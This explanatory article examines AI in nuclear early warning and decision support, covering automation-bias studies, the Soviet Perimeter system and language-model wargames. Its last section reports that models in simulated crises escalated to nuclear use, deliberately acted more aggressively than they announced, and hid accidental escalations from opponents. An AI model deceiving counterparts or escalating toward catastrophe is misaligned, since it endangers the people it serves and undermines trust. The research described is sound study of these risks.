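Britain and France have both made AI central to their defence strategies, and France also wants to avoid depending on others for it. After confidential discussions with experts from the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, Saltini's project concluded that all five see value in AI for early detection, situational awareness and decision support. This does not mean that Britain or France has put modern AI into its nuclear systems. Both keep most or all of their warheads on submarines that can retaliate after an attack, so they have less need than the United States or Russia to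 judge a warning within minutes.

India's reported uses of AI are mostly industrial and, according to Saalman, include producing nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles and managing equipment aboard warships, including nuclear vessels. Indian officials say little about AI in nuclear command, and India has less reason to adopt it quickly because it promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Neither Saalman nor Saltini surveys Pakistan. Evidence of how it uses AI would be especially valuable because it has a shorter warning time and is willing to use nuclear weapons first.

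### Conventional systems that feed the same leaders

AI in ordinary intelligence and planning may matter more than AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because software for a conventional campaign could report that an enemy's missile units are leaving their bases and make a president think a nuclear attack is more likely. It is also arriving faster. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, where, according to AI Frontiers, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks.

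These systems face looser rules. The United States requires human control over nuclear decisions but only human judgement over the use of conventional weapons, and Saalman notes that this difference could cause confusion over aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Agahi thinks the war has already shown the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February that killed more than 150 people. The false report about a Chinese ship in the same spring also came through ordinary intelligence work.

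The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* looks at one supplier, Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. The company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. The magazine doubts that this is good enough when nuclear war is at stake, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing what the software predicted. Someone who forecast every day that North Korea would not launch a missile would be right more than 78% of the time, while a much lower success rate would be impressive for predicting invasions months ahead.

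The magazine's main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or bombing to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. The military must first find the launchers, and AI is good at searching large numbers of images for them. Shanahan, quoted in the magazine, calls the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces especially destabilising. A government that thinks it can no longer hide its missiles may disperse them earlier in a crisis or feel pressure to fire them before losing them. This could happen even if the tracking software was built for a conventional war, and even if it worked badly, as long as the other side believed it worked.

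Better tracking can also reduce tension. Rhombus officials told Politico that their company had helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it looked like it. The company has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism makes sense, because an analyst with more frequent images of a base is less likely to mistake routine movements for an alert.

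### What Perimeter did and did not automate

The Soviet Union went further than any of these systems with Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on. It did not start by itself.
2. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
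3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but people still decided whether to activate the system and whether to fire. It also required an actual explosion, so a false radar track or a reflection of sunlight could not have set it off. This made it more cautious than launch on warning. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the capital was destroyed.

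The third step was the weak point. A broken link is poor evidence that a government is dead, because a single nuclear explosion, or even an accident, might also cut communications. The officer in the bunker would then have had to decide with very little information. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous, which describes it better than the popular term "doomsday machine".

Some American writers want something similar. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons left so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion with two former officials says that the United States does not need one, but that Russia does need an automated chain of command. The difference makes more sense if the main problem is whether leaders would survive to give orders. American submarines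 at sea can wait for orders, and the United States has prepared airborne command posts and a line of successors to give those orders. Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which it could lose if the order came late.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A government might also automate a launch to frighten its opponent. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat has the same effect.

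British participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a second version, in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some participants read that Putin kept control of the decision, while others read that Russia had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if its sensors detected the NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

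The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording, dropping a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament and also used the milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read both explicit threats, in random order.

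Any explicit threat had a clear effect. In the first study, the share of people who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation itself had a less consistent effect, as the table shows.

| Automated threat compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
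| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 11% | No clear difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

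The MPs' answers fit the steering-wheel theory badly. In that theory, automation makes the target back down because the threat is more likely to be carried out. The MPs did not think automation made this more likely, yet somewhat fewer of them were willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they would have found it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

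The effect among MPs was also small. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs, and the difference on the seven-point scale of support was 0.18 points. By comparison, support among MPs fell by 13 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat, so a government could get part of the benefit just by being explicit.

The effect would probably be weaker in a real crisis. Participants were simply told that the automatic system was on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to its enemy, and software is hard to inspect. The government could also secretly keep an override, and its enemy would expect it to. On the other hand, survey participants do not feel the fear that ministers would. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask whether any leader would be willing to build such a system, and they stress that their results are not an argument for building one.

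### Would any leader give the decision away?

AI Frontiers argues that no nuclear-armed state would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An enemy could try to deceive the software by manipulating its inputs, and there has never been a nuclear war to supply training data. US law and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents also stand in the way. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Dictators would be even less willing, since they dislike sharing power. The article adds that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear attacks. They need help finding small, moving targets, but nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen in advance.

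This is persuasive about a leader who is able to give orders, but less so about arrangements for when the leader is dead or out of reach. Self-confidence did not stop the Soviet leadership from building Perimeter, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. In all these cases the authority went to people, which supports a narrower version of the argument. But a leader who fears a surprise attack may care more about guaranteeing retaliation than about who or what carries it out.

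Another possible exception is a leader who wants to give up the option of backing down, though the experiment provides only a modest reason to do so. The MPs were not much more frightened by the machine, and a leader who switched it on would risk it firing by mistake.

The haystack comparison covers only attack. Detecting an incoming missile does mean finding a needle in a haystack, since there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, and the United States has already introduced machine learning for this task. The software that sorts those tracks can affect what a president is told without having any authority over weapons.

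AI Frontiers also says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true, but AI can still influence a leader who has not yet formed a judgement. A president woken at night, for example, might form one from a briefing that officers had prepared with the help of software.

An early example is VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built to estimate the risk of an American first strike, while people still gave the orders. The Soviet Union supplied it with selected data that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 review by a US presidential intelligence board, write that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

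## How could decision-support tools hurry or bend judgement?

A decision-support tool could contribute to a nuclear mistake even if it makes no error and never recommends a launch. Staff could come to expect faster decisions or trust the tool too much, and it could leave out facts that would have made a leader doubt a warning. In a conventional war, it could help one country attack targets that its opponent needs for nuclear retaliation, and two countries' automated systems could react to each other before anyone understood why. Researchers have tested thousands of people for excessive trust in machines, but no published experiment seems to measure how a president's deliberation changes when software shortens the assessment of a warning.

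### Who gets the minutes that a tool saves?

Supporters of AI in warning systems hope that faster assessment will give leaders longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, some of whom feared that leaders who received the analysis sooner might instead feel they should decide sooner.

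Decision-support tools could gradually reduce the president's time to decide without anyone intending it. Suppose a tool delivers an assessment two minutes earlier, so officers start the president's conference call two minutes earlier. They practise with the new timing, and planners write it into the checklists. After a few years, an officer who takes as long as was once normal looks slow.

In Bruce Blair's timetable for a Russian land-based missile, the warning teams report at minute 4, the president's briefing ends at minute 10, and the president must decide by minute 17. The table assumes that software lets the teams report at minute 2 and that the briefing ends at minute 8 instead of 10.

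| Case | Briefing ends (minute) | Decision due (minute) | Minutes to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timetable, no tool | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Tool saves two minutes and the deadline stays put | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| Procedures bring the decision forward by two minutes | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| A rival's missiles arrive two minutes sooner | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Both changes happen | 8 | 13 | 5 |

If the tool saves the president time but the deadline also moves earlier, the president gains only the difference. A rival could make the deadline earlier by stationing missiles closer. It might do so in response to the tool, if its planners want to be able to destroy silos before the other side can react.

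If a tool that saved time led to an earlier deadline, it could also leave the president with less evidence. Radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and software that reads satellite data faster does not change that. With a deadline at minute 17, the president has at least two minutes to think after the radars report. With a deadline at minute 15, there may be no such time, and at minute 13 the president might have to decide on satellite data alone.

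In the favourable case, the president gets the extra minutes at the start, before any radar data arrives. They would still be useful, since Blair found that staff often failed to reach key advisers in time. Two more minutes might be enough to get the defence secretary on the line.

Whether the president gets to use the time a tool saves depends mainly on what sets the deadline. If the missiles' flight time sets it, the president gains the saved time unless the rival changes its forces. If a rehearsed staff routine sets it, the saved time will probably disappear unless the procedures reserve it for deliberation. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI will ultimately depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces that can retaliate after an attack. A president who is confident that the submarines will survive can let the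 deadline at minute 17 pass, so gaining or losing two minutes hardly matters.

Evidence from conventional war suggests how armed forces might use the time that AI saves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, repeats a press report about Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for identifying targets. An operator using it could reportedly approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The operators used the saved time to approve more targets rather than to think longer about each one. The comparison with a president facing a missile warning is loose, because the president has no queue of other decisions. It applies better to the warning staff, who handle many events a day.

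### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It usually develops after a tool has been right for months and the officers who use it have begun to check its results less carefully. When the tool then reports an attack that is not happening, fewer of them look at the raw sensor data, and the president hears that the warning staff agree with the software although they have barely examined its report. Officers can also overlook a real missile because the software did not raise an alert.

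In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, and practised on five pictures. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong, and they could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively trained or still in training.

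Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When an AI advised them, people who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People also changed their answers more often when the pictures were harder.

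These results are weaker evidence of automation bias than the study's title suggests, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant had also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing should often take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguished between good and bad AI advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the risk of being misled because they include many trials in which the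 AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%.

A reviewer like the average cadet would therefore let through about one false report in twelve, while a reviewer like the average member of the public would let through nearly one in five. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, which is sensible. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, though the cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the practice task.

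Kahn and colleagues conclude that people distrust AI far more often than they trust it too much, but that comparison is doubtful. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since the AI was right in roughly half of the trials, this would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct suggestions. The count seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer.

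Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a realistic replica of an AI military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it weakened when the software explained its recommendations.

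If that pattern holds for nuclear weapons, a president would be very reluctant to launch on a machine's advice. But distrust is dangerous when the machine correctly reports that nothing is wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Early-warning officers who expected a war might also dismiss software that correctly labelled an alarm as false.

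None of these experiments reproduces months of watching a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A missile-warning tool would have to be extremely accurate before anyone used it, so its users would rarely see it fail.

### What happened with Patriot, Lavender and Minab?

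During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British aircraft and an American one in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated aid started a series of human and technical failures, and the established practice of favouring automated settings made them worse.

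Automation clearly contributed to these deaths, but Patriot's software was not modern AI, since it followed rules that engineers had written. The accidents also don't show that the individual operators were unusually trusting, because their organisation had made trusting the system the default. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures call for more reliance on an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, the results can be bad even if nobody is biased. Experiments on individuals would not detect this problem.

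Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly helped list 37,000 people as targets in Gaza, raise the same question. Ford quotes claims that operators under pressure acted as a "rubber stamp" for its suggestions, but says he cannot judge whether the claims are fair. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that people had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. In their view, how the software was used reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

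There is even less evidence about AI's role in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Agahi reports that at least 123 of the dead were children, and that the US military used AI in the same war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Those facts do not show that AI selected the school, or that an officer approved a machine's recommendation without checking it. Staff working without AI could also have relied on bad intelligence. The strike is a reason to investigate how the military checks its targets, but automation bias has not yet been documented in this case.

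### When software chooses the facts

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, described epistemic capture, in which AI comes to shape what commanders believe to be true. He considers it more insidious than automation bias, in which an officer accepts a conclusion despite evidence against it. An officer subject to epistemic capture may weigh all the available evidence carefully, but software has determined which evidence is available.

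Suppose a rival is moving missile units and 100 intelligence reports have arrived. Forty fit preparations for an attack and 60 fit a routine exercise. A tool designed to find threats ranks the reports and shows the president's staff the top ten, nine of which fit an attack. Every report is accurate and the tool has recommended nothing. But the staff now believe that 90% of the evidence points to an attack, when the true figure is 40%. If they ask the tool for more detail, it may show them mostly reports that also fit an attack.

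The way a tool presents information can have a similar effect. "A 20% chance of attack" and "an 80% chance of an exercise" might describe the same estimate, but they lead to different discussions. Listing three kinds of strike first and waiting last also makes a strike look like the normal response.

Errors can grow as one program passes its results to another. Shanahan warns that small mistakes could have disproportionate consequences once many AI models are connected. For example, one model might mistake a truck for a missile launcher, another might infer that a unit is dispersing, and a third might write that the rival is preparing for war. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time. A reader who sees only the last model's 90% confidence will overestimate how reliable the conclusion is.

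Human staff have always selected and framed information for leaders, with biases of their own, but a president can ask a briefer what was left out, and rival agencies often disagree about what is important. If every agency uses the same software, they may all leave out the same facts, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The software could also reinforce fears a government already has, as the Soviet program VRYAN did.

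Experiments provide little evidence about epistemic capture. In the aircraft task, participants could check the advice against the picture, whereas someone whose evidence has been filtered has nothing to compare it with. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper presented at a conference in June 2026, argues that decision-support systems may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. The Israeli experiments suggest that people resist such a push when it comes as an explicit recommendation, but they might not notice it in a summary.

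### Could a fast conventional war threaten nuclear forces?

Ford sees more nuclear danger in AI for conventional war than in AI for nuclear command. Leaders fighting another nuclear-armed country have to win battles while controlling escalation, and the same target can matter for both. A command bunker may direct both tanks and nuclear missiles, and some launchers and aircraft can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. Software that ranks targets by how much destroying them would help win the conventional fight might put these near the top.

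The opponent would see its nuclear command system failing and might not know whether this was deliberate. Its leaders could fear losing their nuclear weapons unless they used them soon, or wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. The attacking government might be astonished, because its officers had approved every target for ordinary reasons.

Planners can make this mistake without AI, but AI would give them less time to notice it. Using the Maven figures, ten operators could approve 800 targets an hour instead of 300. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one target in 200 also served the enemy's nuclear forces, they would approve one such target every 15 minutes instead of every 40. If a diplomat then needed half an hour to explain that a strike was not aimed at nuclear weapons, the operators would approve about two more of these targets during the call.

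A wargame provides some evidence of how people behave when they think they can disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, divided 580 players into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In one scenario the neighbour occupied the disputed region, and in a more severe one it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams learned that they could probably use a cyberattack on the neighbour's command system to stop it from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour could do this to them.

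| Who could disable whose nuclear command system | Teams on nuclear alert, milder scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The team could disable the neighbour's | 41% | 21% |
| Each could disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour could disable the team's | 28% | None |
| Neither could | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the gap could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is more convincing. Of the teams in the top row, 45% used the cyber weapon in the milder scenario and 82% in the severe one.

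In the game, vulnerability mostly made players cautious, though many people expect it to be the greater danger because a frightened government might fire first. Some players said they avoided nuclear weapons because they doubted that theirs would work. But many of the vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating launches. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a computer intrusion could have started a nuclear war.

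The game did not involve AI, and its cyber weapon was deliberately more powerful than any likely to exist. Only 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise, and the teams did not face a live opponent. The game still suggests that if an AI system seemed able to find all of a rival's mobile launchers, its owner could become overconfident and the rival could loosen control over its own weapons.

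Combining data in one place may create another target. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised nodes for processing information make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A tool that merges every sensor feed into one picture could become such a node.

### Two automated systems reacting to each other

The most speculative danger is a loop between two countries' software. One side's system detects unusual activity and automatically points more sensors at it, starts jamming, or sends drones to look. The other side's system classifies this as hostile and responds in the same way. Each reaction looks like new evidence of hostility to the other side, so by the time officers ask what started the loop, both countries have real hostile signs to explain.

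If two systems each take 30 seconds to respond to the other, and people need five minutes to understand an event, the systems could make ten moves between them before anyone understood the first. Officers who reviewed the record later might find that both systems had followed their rules at every step.

Physical limits would slow such a loop. Crews have to drive missile launchers out of their garages, and a person normally has to give the launch order. Russia's Perimeter may be an exception. Ford describes it as apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal by itself, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz write that an officer would still have made the decision. On both accounts it would act only after nuclear strikes on the country's territory, so a loop of false alarms could not set it off. The fastest reactions would involve cyber operations, electronic jamming, drones and missile defences.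 For the loop to end in nuclear use, a person would have to decide on it, or the loop would have to bypass the firebreak, a requirement for a separate human decision before an automated process can lead to nuclear escalation. But the people making that decision would be judging a crisis that the machines had already made worse, and their only information about how it started might come from those machines.

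A government can also react to automation that a rival does not have. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that countries would assume the worst and believe that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Ford sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear warfighting once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the remaining task would be to destroy enemy weapons as fast as possible. Even if a government reserved such a mode for that situation, its rivals could not be sure when it was switched on.

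### Could the same tools prevent a mistake?

Better software might have stopped some past false alarms sooner. In June 1980, NORAD took about 15 minutes to judge the reports of incoming missiles false, although the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A program that compared the warning messages with the sensor data could have shown the contradiction within seconds, perhaps before the bomber crews were ordered to start their engines.

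Fewer false alarms would also mean fewer frightening calls. The sensor in the earlier example produces 9,999 false alarms and 99 real ones. Suppose a tool with its own sources of data identifies 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1% of the real ones. About 1,000 false alarms and 98 real ones would remain. About 9% of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 1%, but one more attack would be missed.

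Software can also show how uncertain an estimate is. A human briefer might say that an attack is likely, while a program could show that only one kind of sensor has detected it and that the estimated probability ranges from 5% to 60%. Some workshop participants thought that AI could offset human biases by presenting more balanced, factual analysis. The Israeli and West Point experiments are also encouraging, since users did not simply defer to the machine.

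Ford argues that critics should compare AI with what a president has now, not with unlimited time and a room full of experts. Today the president has only minutes to choose from a limited menu of prepared strikes. If the president wanted to spare certain cities or add a particular base, staff would struggle to work out the consequences in time. A good tool could estimate the military effect and civilian death toll of a new option, allowing the president to exercise more moral judgement than the present system permits.

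This is a serious argument, but it applies to a president who has already decided that the attack is real. Designing a better strike could use up the minutes available to ask whether any strike is justified. A precise casualty estimate might also make a small nuclear attack seem more manageable than it is.

Each of these benefits depends on conditions that a government could test before relying on the tool.

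| Possible benefit | When it should appear | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes false alarms | The software compares sources that reach it by separate routes | One fault or forged report affects every source |
| Shows uncertainty | Testers have checked its estimates against many known events, and users see the doubts | A single confidence score hides what is missing |
| Gives more time | Procedures reserve the saved minutes for the leader, and rivals do not shorten flight times | The deadline moves forward |
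| Improves the options | Officials settle whether the attack is real before they discuss strikes | Comparing strikes crowds out doubts about the warning |

The condition on uncertainty is easier to meet for some questions than others. Engineers have thousands of real launches and false tracks on which to test whether software can recognise a missile. They have no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country, so they cannot check a program's estimate of whether a missile is the start of one. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that software may lack. The case for AI is therefore strongest when the tool answers a narrow technical question and people can check the answer.

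Shanahan accepts that AI could make warning more reliable, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. His objection is to tools that speed up the decision itself, so most of it would not apply to a tool that finds a faulty chip in seconds without changing the president's deadline.

A government can also gain time to decide without AI. If the United States stopped planning to launch its silo missiles on warning, the president would no longer face a decision at minute 17. That change would save far more time than any software, although defenders of the current posture would say it weakens deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed US method for comparing AI with such alternatives.

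## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Some decision-support tools use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. To test what these models would recommend in a crisis, researchers put them in charge of imaginary countries or ask them to advise real ones. The results look contradictory. In the most widely reported study, at least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. In a much larger study, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in both, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

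### How a simulation works

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models and found that all of them escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear use. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 days. Each day, every copy read about its country's aims and the state of the world, then picked from 27 actions. Another language model worked out the consequences. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

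Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used fewer countries and made the models predict each other's moves. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. A turn had four steps:

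1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could trust the other side.
2. It predicted the other side's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action that could be different.
4. The software revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side with the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between them.

A five-point lead in territory won the game. Otherwise the game ended at turn 40, or at a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in some scenarios. The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a numerical value, which the models were not shown.

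| Action | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 | Withdraw and pay reparations |
| Return to start line | 0 | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| Maximum conventional effort | 100 | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| Nuclear threat | 350 | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
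| Limited nuclear use | 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| Expanded nuclear campaign | 725 | Carry out several tactical strikes |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| Final nuclear warning | 950 | Prepare an all-out strike and offer a last chance |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

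### What did the 95% count?

Nuclear use meant any action with a value of 450 or more. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure for nuclear use is easy to misread because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games. King's College London's press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says that nuclear use was less common than threats, then quotes Payne as saying that nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Both statements can be true because a game counted towards the nuclear-use figure even if only one side struck. Claude crossed the nuclear threshold in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2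 in 64%, while the models made nuclear signals in nearly all of their appearances.

Two features of the design probably make the 95% figure too high. First, threats against cities have values of 850 and 950, so they count as nuclear use even if no weapon is detonated. Payne reports three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games might have included no nuclear strike.

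The second is a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could never make an action milder. The 46 accidents were spread over 18 games. Limited nuclear use is the next step after a nuclear threat, so any accident turned a threat into at least limited nuclear use. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

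The share of games that cross the threshold also sounds more alarming than the share of decisions that do. According to the same post, no model chose an action of 450 or above more than 11% of the time. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 11% chance of crossing the threshold, 97% of games would include at least one crossing.

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear strikes rarely made the opponent back down; the paper gives the rate as 14% in one place and 18% in another. The models also seemed to have a different limit on nuclear use from human leaders, who have avoided it entirely since 1945, a norm that scholars call the nuclear taboo. Claude repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never did so, while treating a tactical strike as an ordinary way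 to apply pressure.

### Deception and deadlines

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels of escalation, from a nuclear test meant as a warning to a limited nuclear strike, its actions were more extreme than its signals in 70% of cases. Gemini matched its signals only half the time overall, and sometimes went further than it had announced even when the stakes were low. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models grasped that they could say one thing and do another (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

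The game invited deception, since it asked for an announcement and a separate private action every turn. The accident rule also makes the models look more deceptive than they were. In one of the paper's main examples, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical strikes and chose exactly that, but an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. The paper describes this as GPT-5.2 building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launching an all-out attack after announcing something milder. The models were told privately about their own accidents and could have explained them, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

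GPT-5.2 reacted most strongly to deadlines. Without one, it crossed the nuclear threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

The deadline scenarios were also more frightening, which makes the effect of time hard to isolate, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack and "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the opponent plans to overthrow the government. A third scenario is more convincing evidence of a deadline effect because it concerns mining rights, which go to whoever holds more territory at turn 15. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons both times it played this scenario. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that it was behind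 and had no later turn to recover, so it ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

### The same question asked five times

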